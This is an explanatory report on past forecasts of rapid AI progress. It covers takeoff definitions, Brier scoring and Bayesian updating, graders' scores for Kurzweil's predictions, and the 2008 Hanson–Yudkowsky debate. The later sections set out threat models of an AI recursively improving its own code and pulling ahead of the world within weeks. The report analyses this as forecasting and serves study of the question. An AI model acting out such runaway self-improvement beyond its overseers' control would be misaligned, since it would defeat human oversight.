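# Past forecasts of rapid AI progress: what they got right and wrong, and which evidence should change takeoff forecasts

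## What a takeoff forecast claims and how it is scored

A takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it. The idea goes back at least to the mathematician I. J. Good, who argued in the mid-1960s that a machine able to design better machines would set off an "intelligence explosion", in which progress accelerates because AI systems improve the next AI systems. Nobody has observed a takeoff, but since the late 1990s futurists, AI researchers, companies and forecasting panels have predicted when one would start, how long it would last and which abilities would come first. Many of the dates they gave have passed.

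Scoring a takeoff forecast requires knowing what it claimed, which is hard because most of these forecasts combine several claims that can come true or fail separately.

### Date, speed, mechanism and concentration

A timeline is a forecast of when AI will reach a stated level. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organisation RAND drafted by language models and checked by the human authors, separates three events that people often date as if they were one. A capability first exists in a laboratory, then companies build it into widely used products, and later still it measurably changes the economy. So a computer scientist could expect artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly a system that can do most economically valuable work at least as well as people) by 2030, an economist could expect no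 major effect on jobs until 2045, and both could be right.

The speed of a takeoff is how long it lasts once it has begun, so an early start does not imply a fast takeoff. Some researchers think that a decade or more could separate AI that fully automates AI research from AI that far exceeds people at nearly everything, because work on algorithms yields diminishing returns or because limited hardware and data slow progress. Someone with that view could expect AI research to be fully automated next year and still forecast a slow takeoff.

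Forecasters also disagree about the mechanism of progress, which could be new insight into algorithms, more computing power, or more and better data. The mechanism matters partly because it affects speed. If insight is enough, a program could improve overnight on the machine it already runs on. If the program needs more chips, somebody has to buy, rent or steal them, which takes longer and is easier to notice, as the pseudonymous writer 1a3orn (2023) points out in *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*.

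Finally, forecasts differ on how concentrated progress will be. In a local takeoff, one system or project pulls far ahead of the rest of the world. Alternatively, improvements could spread through sale, imitation and copying, so that the whole economy speeds up together. That could also happen very quickly, so "local" and "fast" are separate claims.

The 2008 debate between the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky shows how one person's record can split along these lines. Paul Christiano, an AI researcher who expects a gradual takeoff, assessed it in a comment on Jotto999 (2022), *Beware boasting about non-existent forecasting track records*. He thought Yudkowsky had done unusually well on mechanism, since general-purpose methods had beaten engineering for each separate skill. But he thought Yudkowsky had done badly on concentration, because AI projects had grown to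 cost billions of dollars and a handful of people taking over the world with AI looked even less likely than in 2008. Hanson did better on concentration, though Christiano called his timeline of some 300 years "particularly crazy". An overall grade for either man would have hidden most of these differences. The verdicts are those of one reader with a stake in the question, and Christiano himself said that several of the bets remained open.

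### Fast, slow and continuous

In this report, a fast takeoff lasts from hours to about a year, and a slow takeoff spreads over several years, with large economic effects before it ends. Other writers define the terms differently. According to Sarma and colleagues, the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls a takeoff slow if it takes decades or centuries, moderate if it takes months or years, and fast if it takes minutes to days. Yudkowsky used "fast" to mean weeks or hours. A takeoff of eight months would therefore be fast by this report's definition and moderate by Bostrom's, and it would count as a miss for Yudkowsky. Christiano uses the growth of the world economy instead of the takeoff's length, and calls a takeoff slow if output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles in a single year.

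None of these definitions requires a discontinuity, meaning a jump on some measure equal to many years of progress at the earlier rate. Continuous progress can still be fast, though people often treat "continuous" as a synonym for "slow". A worked example in the discussion of *A slow takeoff might still look fast* assumes that AI can fully substitute for human labour, so that total output is human output plus AI output, and that AI output triples every year. If human output stays at 1, the results are as follows.

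| Year | AI output | Total output | Growth over the year before |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01 | 1.01 | |
| 1 | 0.04 | 1.04 | 2% |
| 2 | 0.11 | 1.11 | 7% |
| 3 | 0.33 | 1.33 | 20% |
| 4 | 1 | 2 | 50% |
| 5 | 3 | 4 | 100% |

AI output triples every year in this example, with no breakthrough in year 4, yet growth of the whole economy rises from an ordinary 2% to 100% in four years. With a little growth in human output added, total output also more than doubles between year 0 and year 4, so this takeoff counts as slow by Christiano's test. If AI output had quadrupled every year instead, the first one-year doubling would have come without a four-year doubling before it, and the takeoff would have counted as fast. The calculation leaves out every bottleneck, such as tasks that AI cannot do and factories that take years to build, and these could slow growth a great deal. But it shows that forecasts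 of smooth progress and startling progress may describe the same outcome.

### Resolution rules

Before a forecast can be scored, someone has to resolve it, which means deciding whether the event happened under rules stated beforehand. Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, argues that a dated forecast needs a defined target, a variable against which progress is measured (such as time or training compute, the computing power used to train a system), and a rule for when a system has crossed the threshold. The measurements also have to be comparable throughout, but often they are not.

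Costa's own example is the time horizon: the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that an AI completes at a stated success rate. The research organisation METR publishes this measure and has revised it. Costa took seven systems that METR had scored on both version 1.0 and version 1.1 and fitted a line between the two sets of scores on a logarithmic scale. The slope was 1.21, so a twofold difference between two systems' horizons on the old version becomes about 2.3-fold on the new one. With only seven systems, the size of the effect is uncertain (the 95% interval for the slope is 1.02 to 1.39). But the same systems appear to have improved faster because the measure changed, so a forecast such as "a horizon of one month by 2028" should name the version it uses.

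A clear rule can still pick out something other than what the forecaster had in mind. The forecasting site Metaculus had a question on when a single AI system would both handle certain language tasks and play a game. David Johnston, one of its forecasters, wrote in the discussion under Jotto999's essay that his main doubt had been whether anyone would bother to combine these abilities in one system, since each might be well within reach long before anyone combined them. In 2022 DeepMind presented Gato, a single system that did both kinds of task, and Johnston moved his date from 2034 to 2026. Much of what he learned was about what interested researchers, so a reader who took the question's date as an estimate of when machines would become "general" would have misread the shift.

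### Calibration and the Brier score

A forecaster is well calibrated if events given a 10% probability happen about one time in ten, those given 70% about seven times in ten, and so on. Calibration is a property of a set of forecasts, so a forecaster isn't wrong just because one event given 10% happens, though a run of such events would suggest poor calibration.

Forecasts can also be perfectly calibrated but uninformative. Suppose 20 of 100 questions resolve yes. A forecaster who gives every question a 20% chance is perfectly calibrated, but her forecasts don't distinguish one question from another. A second forecaster gives 80% to 20 of the questions, of which 16 resolve yes, and 5% to the other 80, of which 4 resolve yes. Her forecasts are just as well calibrated, and they are far more useful because they separate the likely outcomes from the unlikely ones.

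The Brier score, which takes its name from the meteorologist Glenn Brier, rewards both qualities. It is the squared distance between the stated probability *p* and the outcome *o*, where *o* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not:

score = (*p* − *o*)²

Lower is better. For a series of forecasts one takes the average. The forecaster who always says 20% in the example above averages 0.16, and the one who tells the questions apart averages 0.07. Saying 50% to everything earns 0.25. (Some authors add up the scores for "yes" and "no", which doubles all these figures.)

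Suppose Anna gives an event a 10% chance, Ben gives it 30%, and it happens. Anna scores (0.1 − 1)² = 0.81 and Ben scores (0.3 − 1)² = 0.49. Ben's lower score is better, although he too thought the event unlikely. If it had not happened, Anna would have scored 0.01 and Ben 0.09. Ben therefore beats Anna by 0.32 if the event happens and loses to her by 0.08 if it doesn't, so over many such questions he does better if more than one in five resolve yes.

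Squaring the error rewards forecasters for reporting the probability they believe. If events of some kind happen with frequency *q*, a forecaster who always gives them probability *p* will have an average squared error of (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*). She can't control the second term, and the first is smallest when *p* equals *q*, so exaggerating or hedging would raise the error she expects.

An average score of 0.15 may be excellent on hard questions and poor on easy ones, so forecasters are usually compared on the same questions. A median date alone is not enough to score a forecast. "Median 2040" means only that the forecaster put half the probability before 2040. If the event happens in 2027, the score depends on how much probability the forecaster gave to it happening by the end of 2027, which many published forecasts omit.

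These scoring methods can't yet be applied to forecasts of takeoff itself, because there is no outcome to compare them with. Sarma and colleagues noted in early 2026 that AGI is a one-time event that had not yet occurred, so nobody has a track record of forecasting it. They added that good calibration on short, well-specified questions may not carry over to long, vague ones.

### Changing one's mind before the takeoff

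What people can do in the meantime is ask how far each observation along the way should shift their beliefs. Bayes' rule gives the answer, and it is simplest in odds:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of the observation under one hypothesis divided by its probability under another. Suppose a forecaster gives a fast takeoff 20% and a slow one 80%, which puts the odds of a fast takeoff at 1:4. She then observes something she would have given a 60% chance if a fast takeoff were coming and a 30% chance if a slow one were. The likelihood ratio is 2, so the odds double to 1:2, and her probability of a fast takeoff rises to 33%.

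Only the ratio of the two probabilities determines how far an observation should change her view. An observation with probabilities of 6% and 3% would have been much more surprising, but it would have changed her view by exactly as much. A result expected under both hypotheses, such as higher test scores next year, should hardly change it at all. The same is true of a result that bears on a different claim. If AI passes some milestone five years early, that is strong evidence about timelines, but it is evidence about takeoff speed only if fast-takeoff views made the early arrival more likely than slow-takeoff views did.

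The same formula applies to Anna and Ben's event. Ben gave it three times the probability that Anna did, so a listener who had trusted their models equally should now favour Ben's by 3:1. That shift is meaningful but far too small to settle which of them understands the subject.

Two observations with a ratio of 2 each would move the odds from 1:4 to 1:1 if they are independent under each hypothesis. Observations about AI often aren't. Costa counted 71 quantitative findings in his sample of the public record and traced 52 of them to a single METR programme. If that programme's tasks make AI systems look more capable than they are, all 52 findings share the error, and a forecaster who multiplies their ratios as if they were independent will become much more confident than the evidence justifies.

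### How old forecasts mislead their judges

Most of the forecasts in this report came without resolution rules, so someone has to grade them years later, and the grading can go wrong in several ways.

One way to misjudge a forecaster is to work from selected quotations. Anyone who has written about the future for twenty years has said some things that now look foolish and others that now look prescient, so critics and admirers can both find plenty to quote. *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* (Garfinkel 2022) listed Yudkowsky's misses, and Garfinkel later acknowledged that he had picked the first examples that came to mind and should have said so. A reply to him argued that grading people this way also favours those who say little, since they leave no bold claims to quote. It helps to fix the sample in advance, as 1a3orn did by keeping to one document of about 700 pages, but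 the judge still decides which sentences in it are predictions.

Vague wording does more damage. In 2022 the LessWrong user habryka, commenting on Jotto999's essay, guessed that teams of about ten people would keep advancing the frontier of AI. Ten months later another user, Zack Davis, counted 290 names on the list of contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4. Habryka agreed that this was evidence against him, but added that his view had also predicted large contributions from huge teams. Both statements are fair, because habryka had not specified how many advances had to come from small teams, or by when. No number of names could therefore have refuted his guess.

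A forecast without a probability can't be given a Brier score, so judges instead ask which side's worldview made the outcome less surprising. This amounts to estimating a likelihood ratio by intuition. Davis objected that this is no substitute for a track record, because someone who can argue for a view can argue about as easily, after the fact, that the view gave reason to expect what happened. His objection seems right when neither side had predicted anything specific. The test is more useful when a forecaster committed to a claim that the other side explicitly denied.

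Many AGI forecasts cannot be scored yet. Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster of AI progress, wrote in the same thread that he trusted his own AGI forecasts over the typical one on Metaculus but could not point to a track record, because most of the AGI questions would not resolve for years. The forecasts that have resolved are a biased sample. Someone who said in 2005 that human-level AI would arrive by 2020 has already been proved wrong, whereas someone who said 2060 could have failed by now only if it had already arrived. A tally made today will therefore include nearly all the errors of people who predicted AI too early and few of the errors of people who predicted it too late. A missed date also doesn't test a claim about takeoff speed. If someone predicted AGI by 2010 and a takeoff within weeks of it, the date was wrong but the prediction about takeoff is still untested.

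## Kurzweil's dated predictions for 2009 and 2019

Ray Kurzweil, an American inventor of reading machines for the blind and commercial speech-recognition systems, published hundreds of dated predictions in *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999). The book describes life in 2009, 2019, 2029 and 2099, mostly in the present tense. Several people have since graded the predictions for 2009 and 2019 one by one. Their scores range from 7% to 94%, and much of the spread comes from differences in how they graded.

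### The law of accelerating returns

The dates rest on an argument that Kurzweil (2001) sets out in *The Law of Accelerating Returns*. He observes that people use their existing tools to make better ones, so technology improves faster as it gets better. Success also attracts money, which speeds up progress further. Each method eventually reaches its limits, but Kurzweil expects a new one to take over when that happens. A series of S-shaped curves, each with a slow start, a steep rise and a levelling off, would then form one continuing exponential.

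His main evidence is the price of computing. He plotted 49 calculators and computers from across the twentieth century by the number of calculations per second that $1,000 would buy. The curve kept rising as electromechanical machines gave way to relays, then vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits. It also steepened, with performance per dollar doubling every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and about every year by the time he wrote.

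He explained the steepening with a small model. Let *V* be the computing power that a fixed sum buys, *W* the stock of knowledge about how to build computers, and *N* the amount spent on computing. Kurzweil assumes that *V* is proportional to *W*, and that knowledge grows in proportion to all the computing in use:

d*W*/d*t* = *k* × *N* × *V*

If spending stays constant, *W* and *V* grow exponentially. If spending grows exponentially too, the growth rate itself rises exponentially, which Kurzweil calls double exponential growth. The curve he fitted to his 49 machines was:

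log₁₀(calculations per second for $1,000) = 6 × 3.4^((year − 1900)/100) − 11

To get a date from this curve, Kurzweil needed an estimate of the brain's computing speed, which the roboticist Hans Moravec also made. Kurzweil multiplied 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections each and 200 calculations per second per connection, which gives 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second. The curve reaches that figure in late 2023. If the brain does ten times as many calculations, the date moves by only three years, so Kurzweil could be very unsure about the brain's speed and still feel sure of the decade.

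Kurzweil's predictions did depend on the curve being right, though. Dan Luu, an engineer who has graded the records of several futurists, points out that chip designers in the late 1990s already considered the steepest growth temporary and expected that shrinking transistors would soon stop bringing the speed gains it had before. Kurzweil extrapolated the curve without asking what was producing it. He did expect transistors to stop shrinking by 2019, but he was confident that three-dimensional circuits, perhaps made from carbon nanotubes, would continue the trend.

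Kurzweil accepted that hardware alone would not produce intelligence. He thought the "most compelling" route to the software was to scan the brain in fine detail and copy its design, eventually using blood-cell-sized robots travelling through the capillaries. But in 2001 he also described training large neural networks to read, and wrote that computers would understand what they read by the second decade of the century and could then be given all the world's literature. This fairly describes how companies came to build language models.

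From all this he predicted human-level AI by 2029. *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) added a date of 2045 for the Singularity, when people who have merged with their machines would be about a billion times more intelligent. The two dates are sixteen years apart, so Kurzweil forecast a slow takeoff by the definitions used here. He also denied that it would involve any mathematical discontinuity, and said the curve would only look vertical to people living through it.

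### What he said would happen

Kurzweil wrongly predicted that by 2009 "the majority of text is created using continuous speech recognition". In *How My Predictions Are Faring* (2010), he marked this "partially correct" because a good dictation app had reached the iPhone in December 2009. Speech recognition became accurate and common over the following decade, but most people kept typing.

Kurzweil came closer with his prediction in the book that telephones that translate speech would be "commonly used for many language pairs" by 2009. He called it "essentially correct", but his best evidence was a handful of new products, chiefly Jibbigo, a Spanish–English app released that October. Elsewhere in the same document, he marked a very similar prediction, that listening machines that translate in real time would be in common use, as simply "correct", citing the same app. A reader looking back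 in 2020 judged that translation apps for ordinary conversation had become a reality only in the previous few years, so Kurzweil was right about the technology but roughly ten years early.

He was also early about supercomputers, though by less. He expected the top machine of 2009 to perform 20 quadrillion operations per second. In late 2010 the fastest one ran at about an eighth of that speed, and IBM planned to start up a machine that matched his prediction in 2012.

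Kurzweil's predictions about virtual reality were much less accurate. He wrote of 2019 that "the all-enveloping tactile environment is now widely available and fully convincing". He expected people to use it for medical examinations and for sex, and often to prefer it to meeting in person. Nothing like this had happened by 2019.

He was also far too optimistic about life expectancy. In 2001 he wrote that within ten years medicine would be "adding more than a year every year" to the human life span, so people's expected remaining years would increase as they aged. He put the current gain at "almost a half a year every year". Luu notes that the actual gain was about 0.2 years per year in the United States and 0.3 worldwide, and that much of the worldwide gain came from fewer early deaths, which does little to extend the longest lives. By 2016 Kurzweil had moved the date to about 2029.

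### From 94% to 7%

Kurzweil graded his predictions for 2009 twice. In January 2010 he told a blogger that he had made 108 of them in one of his books, as the science journalist John Rennie reports in IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil's Slippery Futurism*. By October he counted 147 in the same book and judged 115 entirely correct and 12 essentially correct, meaning that he expected them to come true within a year or two. Together these two groups make up the 86% that his admirers often quote.

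Stuart Armstrong, a researcher who studies AI predictions, wanted people other than Kurzweil to grade Kurzweil's predictions. For *Assessing Kurzweil* (2013), he divided the predictions for 2009 into 172 statements and asked nine volunteers to mark each as true, weakly true, undecidable, weakly false or false. A second group marked them through Youtopia, a website where people earned points for volunteering. In 2020 he repeated the exercise with 105 statements about 2019, and 34 volunteers made 3,078 judgements.

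| Graders | Statements | True or nearly | Undecided or partly true | False or mostly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil, January 2010 | 108 for 2009 | 94% | 3% | 3% |
| Kurzweil, October 2010 | 147 for 2009 | 86% | 12% | 2% |
| Armstrong's nine volunteers | 172 for 2009 | 42% | 12% | 46% |
| Armstrong's Youtopia group | 172 for 2009 | 30% | 13% | 57% |
| Armstrong's volunteers in 2020 | 105 for 2019 | about 24% | about 10% | about 66% |

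The last row breaks down into about 12% true, 12% weakly true, 15% weakly false and slightly more than half false. The volunteers were unanimous on only five statements, all of which they marked false. Those five concerned virtual reality or lifelike contact at a distance.

Kurzweil's allowance for lateness explains little of the gap between his own score and the volunteers' scores. He argues that he specified his predictions by decade, so one that comes true in 2011 should count. But without the 12 "essentially correct" predictions, he would still have 78%, far above what either group of volunteers gave him.

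Most of the difference comes from how he interprets his own wording. The book says that people in 2009 "typically have at least a dozen computers on and around their bodies". To get near a dozen, Kurzweil counted the printer on a person's desk. He also counted each core of a chip as a computer, and said that multi-core chips would soon take the total past a dozen. He predicted that many flying weapons would be "the size of small birds, or smaller" and marked this essentially correct too, but the deployed aircraft he cited was an observation drone with a wingspan of four and a half feet. When the book says something will be "common", he tends to count the prediction as correct if a product is on sale.

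Rennie found that a prediction Kurzweil made in a 2005 talk was also open to interpretation: "By 2010 computers will disappear." Taken literally, this was false. If it meant only that phones and other small devices would take over many of a computer's jobs, that was already happening when he said it, since smartphones were on sale and some of his audience were probably carrying one.

Kurzweil's score also depends on how the text is divided into predictions. He predicted that intelligent roads would be in use for long-distance travel, but that local roads would still be mostly conventional. Armstrong counted this as two predictions, and one of his volunteers marked the first false and the second true. Kurzweil therefore got half credit for predicting that local roads would mostly stay the same. Splitting can also lower his score, because if three claims depend on a fourth that fails, one mistake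 counts four times.

A reader of Armstrong's results suggested that some of the volunteers may not have known what was on the market or, conversely, that Kurzweil may think new technologies are more widespread than they are. Kurzweil's own evidence makes the second explanation easier to believe, because it relies heavily on prototypes and on apps only weeks old.

Luu's 7% comes from a different list than the 147 predictions. He took the list from Wikipedia, after the entrepreneur Peter Diamandis had cited it when praising Kurzweil's accuracy, and checked whether it supported a figure like 86% for important, non-obvious predictions. Because one person graded this separate list to a harsher standard, the 7% and 86% are not directly comparable. Luu's figure is more useful when compared with his other grades. He gave the physicist Michio Kaku 3% and the futurist Patrick Dixon 10%, which makes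 Kurzweil's score ordinary for a futurist. Luu also gave 100% to the economist Bryan Caplan, who mostly bets against other people's rash predictions, so a high score can reflect caution as well as foresight.

### Does 30% beat chance?

Despite the low scores, Armstrong thought Kurzweil "an acceptable prognosticator, with very poor self-assessment". He argued that even the 30% from the Youtopia group is far better than chance, because the predictions were specific claims rather than yes-or-no questions, which a coin flip would get right half the time.

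That is true, but chance is too weak a baseline. When readers asked what the chance rate was, nobody could calculate it, because the predictions were too varied and sometimes too vague. Statements generated at random would nearly all be false, so any informed adult would easily do better. A fairer comparison is with what a well-read person would have predicted in 1999. One reader proposed asking non-experts which of Kurzweil's next predictions they believed, then comparing the results ten years later. Another remembered doing something similar in the margins of the 1999 book while at school, and hoped the copy was still at home.

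Without such a baseline, easy predictions inflate the score. Armstrong told his 2020 volunteers to ignore how trivial or specific a statement was, and they gave their highest accuracy rating to the prediction that the human underclass would continue to be an issue. Kurzweil also gets credit for predicting in his 1990 book that people would use networked computers for everyday business. But Rennie points out that in 1987 the French were already using almost three million terminals on their national Minitel service to look up phone numbers and talk to strangers.

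Many of the hits are also related. Someone who correctly expects chips to keep getting cheaper can use that to make predictions about laptops, phones, cameras and supercomputers, which will largely succeed or fail together. The 52 hits among 172 statements (30 per cent) therefore amount to far fewer than 52 independent successes. They are probably enough to show that Kurzweil predicted better than a random guesser would, but they can't show that the law of accelerating returns was the reason.

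Kurzweil's score fell from 42% for 2009 to about 24% for 2019, which counts against the law more directly. Some decline was likely because longer forecasts are usually harder. But his theory is supposed to do especially well over long periods, when a steep exponential should outweigh the small delays that spoil short forecasts.

### The forecast for 2029

Kurzweil's most important date has not yet arrived. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) quotes him as claiming that an AI will be able to "do everything that any human being can do" by 2029. He has also said that a computer will pass the Turing test by then, meaning that human judges will be unable to tell it from a person in conversation. In 2002 he made a $20,000 bet on the Turing test prediction with the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor, under detailed rules. The two predictions are very different, because a machine could pass the test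 under those rules without being able to do a plumber's job.

As of October 2026, both remain open. Kurzweil's date was not the consensus when he chose it. At a 2006 conference marking fifty years of AI research, the most popular answers to when a computer would pass the Turing test were "in 25 years" and "in 50 years". He has not changed this date, though he has changed his date for radical life extension.

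Kurzweil's record gives some reason to expect his predicted dates to be too early. Readers of the 2019 results suggested that his predictions come true a decade late, or that everything takes twice as long as he thinks. For a forecast made in 1999 for 2029, the first correction gives 2039 and the second gives 2059. Nobody has shown that either correction fits. They may not suit this forecast because one reader, who had graded the earlier predictions and skimmed those for 2019, thought Kurzweil was much better on software than on hardware or biology. That is only an impression, but it would matter most for forecasts about AI.

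In a film Kurzweil made, a program fails the Turing test in 2029 and passes in 2033. He argues that Kapor would then win their bet but that his own vision would still be "essentially correct". That is reasonable as a claim about who had the better picture of the future, since Kapor doubts that a machine will pass for centuries, if at all. The dated forecast would nevertheless be wrong. A pass in 2029 would support Kurzweil's date more than his reasoning, because neural networks trained on text would have passed before a scanned and copied brain, which he thought the likelier route.

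## The 2008 Hanson–Yudkowsky debate on sudden self-improvement

Kurzweil dated human-level AI by estimating when computers would match the brain's speed. Eliezer Yudkowsky thought this reasoning entirely wrong. He argued that a good enough program would need far less computing power than a brain, so a small team might write one without waiting for better hardware. He thought the program might then improve itself far beyond human ability within weeks. Robin Hanson thought this very unlikely, and they debated it in a long series of blog posts in late 2008. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the posts, a transcript of a live debate from 2011, and a technical report that Yudkowsky wrote afterwards.

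### Yudkowsky's early dates

In 1999, when he was about twenty, Yudkowsky expected nanotechnology able to build things atom by atom "no later than 2010". Garfinkel recounts in *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* that Yudkowsky thought somebody would almost certainly misuse it, and that human extinction was the likely result. Yudkowsky knew that one projection reached the atomic scale only around 2035, and that Eric Drexler, the engineer who popularised nanotechnology, was suggesting 2013. He thought recent laboratory results had made these estimates out of date. No such technology existed by the end of 2010.

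His fear of nanotechnology also explains his first target date for AI. Yudkowsky (1999), in *The Plan to Singularity*, proposed building a "seed AI", a program that would start less intelligent than a person but could redesign itself. He wanted it by 2010, and preferably by 2005, so that it would arrive before nanotechnology. He called this a deadline and "not the most likely date", so it would be unfair to score it as a forecast. He also wrote that a mind was too complex for any single project with realistic funding, and hoped that open-source programmers and a new industry would share the work.

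He soon changed his mind about that. In January 2001, a correspondent complained that the date for superhuman AI kept moving, from 2035 to 2025 and now to 2008. Yudkowsky (2001), in *Re: What's in store for 2008?*, replied that the date had moved mainly because he had worked out how to build the AI himself on a Beowulf network, a cluster of ordinary computers. He had also cut his estimate of the computing power needed for human-level intelligence by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000. He reasoned that neurons work at only about 200 steps a second, so the brain needs vast numbers of them in parallel to do what a fast processor can do in sequence, just as a spreadsheet would need massively parallel hardware if it had to run on a 200-hertz chip.

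This time he gave a range that ended in 2020 and told his correspondent that 2025 was ridiculously late. Another document from 2001 said that his team's AI would surpass humans between 2005 and 2020, probably around 2008 or 2010. The team built no such system. Yudkowsky later asked readers to treat anything he wrote in 2001 or earlier as the work of a different person. That is reasonable for views he has given up, but he kept some of them after 2001. Garfinkel found that in 2005 Yudkowsky still seemed to think a very small, brilliant team could build artificial general intelligence from his theory. By the time of the debate, he no longer claimed to know even the decade in which it would be built, but he still expected a small team and modest hardware to be enough.

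### The argument for a sudden jump

Yudkowsky used the word "FOOM" for an event in which one AI would, over weeks or hours, become much smarter than anything else in existence and could then quickly develop technology that would take people decades. He borrowed the phrase "a brain in a box in a basement" to describe how he pictured it starting.

In Yudkowsky's scenario, a small team much like the AI projects of 2008 combines published research with a few deep insights of its own. The team uses these to write a program that understands programming well enough to improve its own code. The improved program is better at finding the next improvement, and the process repeats. Yudkowsky guessed that about ten insights separated existing AI from superhuman AI, and that perhaps only one or two of them were important.

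Whether such a loop runs away depends on how much each round yields. Suppose that an improvement worth one unit lets the AI find others worth *k* units, which lead to others worth *k*², and so on. The total is

1 + *k* + *k*² + *k*³ + …

which comes to 2 if *k* is 0.5 and to 10 if *k* is 0.9. If *k* is 1 or more, the total has no limit. The length of each round matters as well. With *k* at 2, the gains per round grow about a thousandfold in ten rounds, which takes ten weeks at one round a week and ten years at one round a year. A fast takeoff therefore needs both high returns and short rounds.

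Yudkowsky thought software could supply both. In the technical report *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, he expected "returns on algorithms to dominate" during an intelligence explosion. With better algorithms, the AI also wouldn't have to wait for new chips. He ranked better minds above larger or faster ones, and ranked having more minds last. In 2008 he estimated that a mind about as smart as a human's could probably run on a desktop computer from that year, and maybe on one from 1996.

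Much of Yudkowsky's evidence came from biology. A human brain is about four times the size of a chimpanzee's, but only humans have science. He attributed most of the difference to better algorithms, so a fairly small change in design would have produced an enormous change in ability. Natural selection, a simple process with no foresight, produced this design, and the human genome fits in less than a gigabyte. Garfinkel is willing to grant that the genome's size implies a human-equivalent system could take as few as ten million lines of code. He points out that computing power could still be the main obstacle, since a short program may need an enormous computer.

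Finally, Yudkowsky expected the gains to stay with one project. AI researchers in 2008 used such different designs that he could hardly imagine one system using what another had learned.

Hanson asked Yudkowsky about a jump of twenty orders of magnitude of economic growth in a week. Garfinkel says in his main text that Yudkowsky found something like this at least plausible, but the answer he quotes in a footnote is more moderate. Yudkowsky said that the figure did not sound right, except perhaps at the very end, once the AI had nanotechnology. He expected "some number of years" to bring an AI to a critical point, then a hundredfold to millionfold improvement before nanotechnology, and more after that. This forecast is still extreme, but it allows for years of ordinary progress first.

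### Hanson's reply

Hanson opened the debate with an imaginary company called UberTool. The company plans to improve a set of tools, use the better tools to improve them again, and keep the results to itself until it can take over most industries. He asked what it would take to convince an investor that this had even a tiny chance of working.

Hanson's real example was Douglas Engelbart, who argued in 1962 that people could use computers to build better computer tools, then use those to build even better ones. In 1968 his team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. Hanson considered this about the most favourable historical case for a runaway team, but Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and the team dispersed. Hanson thought that useful tools need "thousands of small insights", mostly from a large community of builders and users, rather than some key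 idea that Engelbart had missed, so even a look at modern software would not have helped him much.

Yudkowsky answered that Engelbart's work was not recursive enough, meaning that *k* in the sum above was too small. A mouse makes an inventor slightly more productive, whereas an AI that rewrites itself improves the inventor. Hanson replied that he did not see why AIs would have a greater cumulative advantage than human teams with good tools. Engelbart's history could not settle the disagreement because it did not involve AI.

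Hanson also read the human–chimpanzee gap differently. People have had language for perhaps a million years, and he thought they became powerful mainly by accumulating what others had learned. He argued that if someone gave a group of humans better brains and left them alone in a forest, the rest of humanity would still outcompete them. An AI in a basement would be in a similar position, since it would lack most of the knowledge and tools that make people productive.

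Hanson therefore expected AI to improve through many small contributions, cheaper hardware and a great deal of "content", his word for accumulated knowledge and skills. He thought most AI successes came when falling costs let people "implement old methods more vigorously".

Hanson listed factors that would decide whether one project pulled ahead, and Yudkowsky accepted all of them and added some. A lead grows if quality depends on a few crucial choices, or if winning once makes it easier to win again. It shrinks if competitors can copy one another, use common standards or depend on each other's products. Hanson thought information leaked much more easily in modern economies, and that new technologies usually begin in many incompatible styles and then converge. So he expected AIs, their owners and the surrounding economy to speed up together. He also expected this growth to be very fast, partly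 because the world economy had sped up abruptly a few times before.

### Grading the testable claims

Several of these disagreements are about things that could happen well before any takeoff. In a 2023 review of the debate, 1a3orn graded them by which man's followers would have been less surprised by events. The table mostly follows those grades.

| Claim | Yudkowsky | Hanson | Less surprised | What graders dispute |
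|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyc, a hand-built database of facts, is a promising route to AI | No | Yes | Yudkowsky | Very little |
| Brain emulation will arrive before AI | Probably not | Slightly more likely than not | Yudkowsky | How much it matters, since both were very unsure |
| AI systems will easily share what they have learned | No | Yes, once designs converge | Hanson | Whether reusing parts of a model counts |
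| Better algorithms will spread between systems | Mostly no | Yes | Hanson | Whether Yudkowsky was talking about human research |
| Powerful AI will need huge computing power | No, a 2008 desktop might do | Yes | Hanson | Whether better ideas could have replaced the hardware |
| AI will need content that people have made | Not much | Yes | Hanson, narrowly | Whether games or language models are the better test |

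Cyc's creator, Douglas Lenat, had earlier written Eurisko, a program that Yudkowsky called the best existing AI in 1999. Lenat concluded from Eurisko that AIs learned slowly because they knew so little, so his team began entering facts about the world into Cyc by hand. Hanson found this reasonable and expected serious AI projects to import Cyc's knowledge. Yudkowsky proposed testing a program by replacing its English words with random symbols and seeing what it could still do. The chess computer Deep Blue would play as well as before, but he thought Cyc would be left with a little mathematics and no knowledge of the world.

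Yudkowsky was right about Cyc, since builders of language models have not needed to import it. By 2011 Hanson had conceded that Lenat might have collected too little content, or the wrong kind. Lenat's general lesson has held up better than his database, because language models also became useful by taking in a huge amount of knowledge, though they learned it from text without anyone writing it out as logical statements.

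A brain emulation is a detailed scan of a human brain that runs as software. By 2023 emulation looked about as distant as it had in 2008, while AI had advanced a great deal. This is weak evidence for Yudkowsky's view. Suppose Hanson gave emulation a 55% chance of arriving first and Yudkowsky gave it 20% (neither man stated these numbers). Even if AI does arrive first, the likelihood ratio in Yudkowsky's favour would be only 80 to 45, or about 1.8.

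On sharing, Hanson predicted that AI designs would converge, and they did. Most leading systems came to use neural networks, largely of one type, the transformer. Researchers can adapt a language model to handle images, or reuse what a network learned from one set of pictures for another task. They can sometimes even combine two versions of the same model by averaging the numbers inside them. 1a3orn called Hanson the clear winner here, which surprised several readers who thought Yudkowsky had won the point. They objected that developers still train most new models from scratch, and that averaging generally works only if the models have a common origin. Developers have no simple way to transfer knowledge between two language models that were trained independently.

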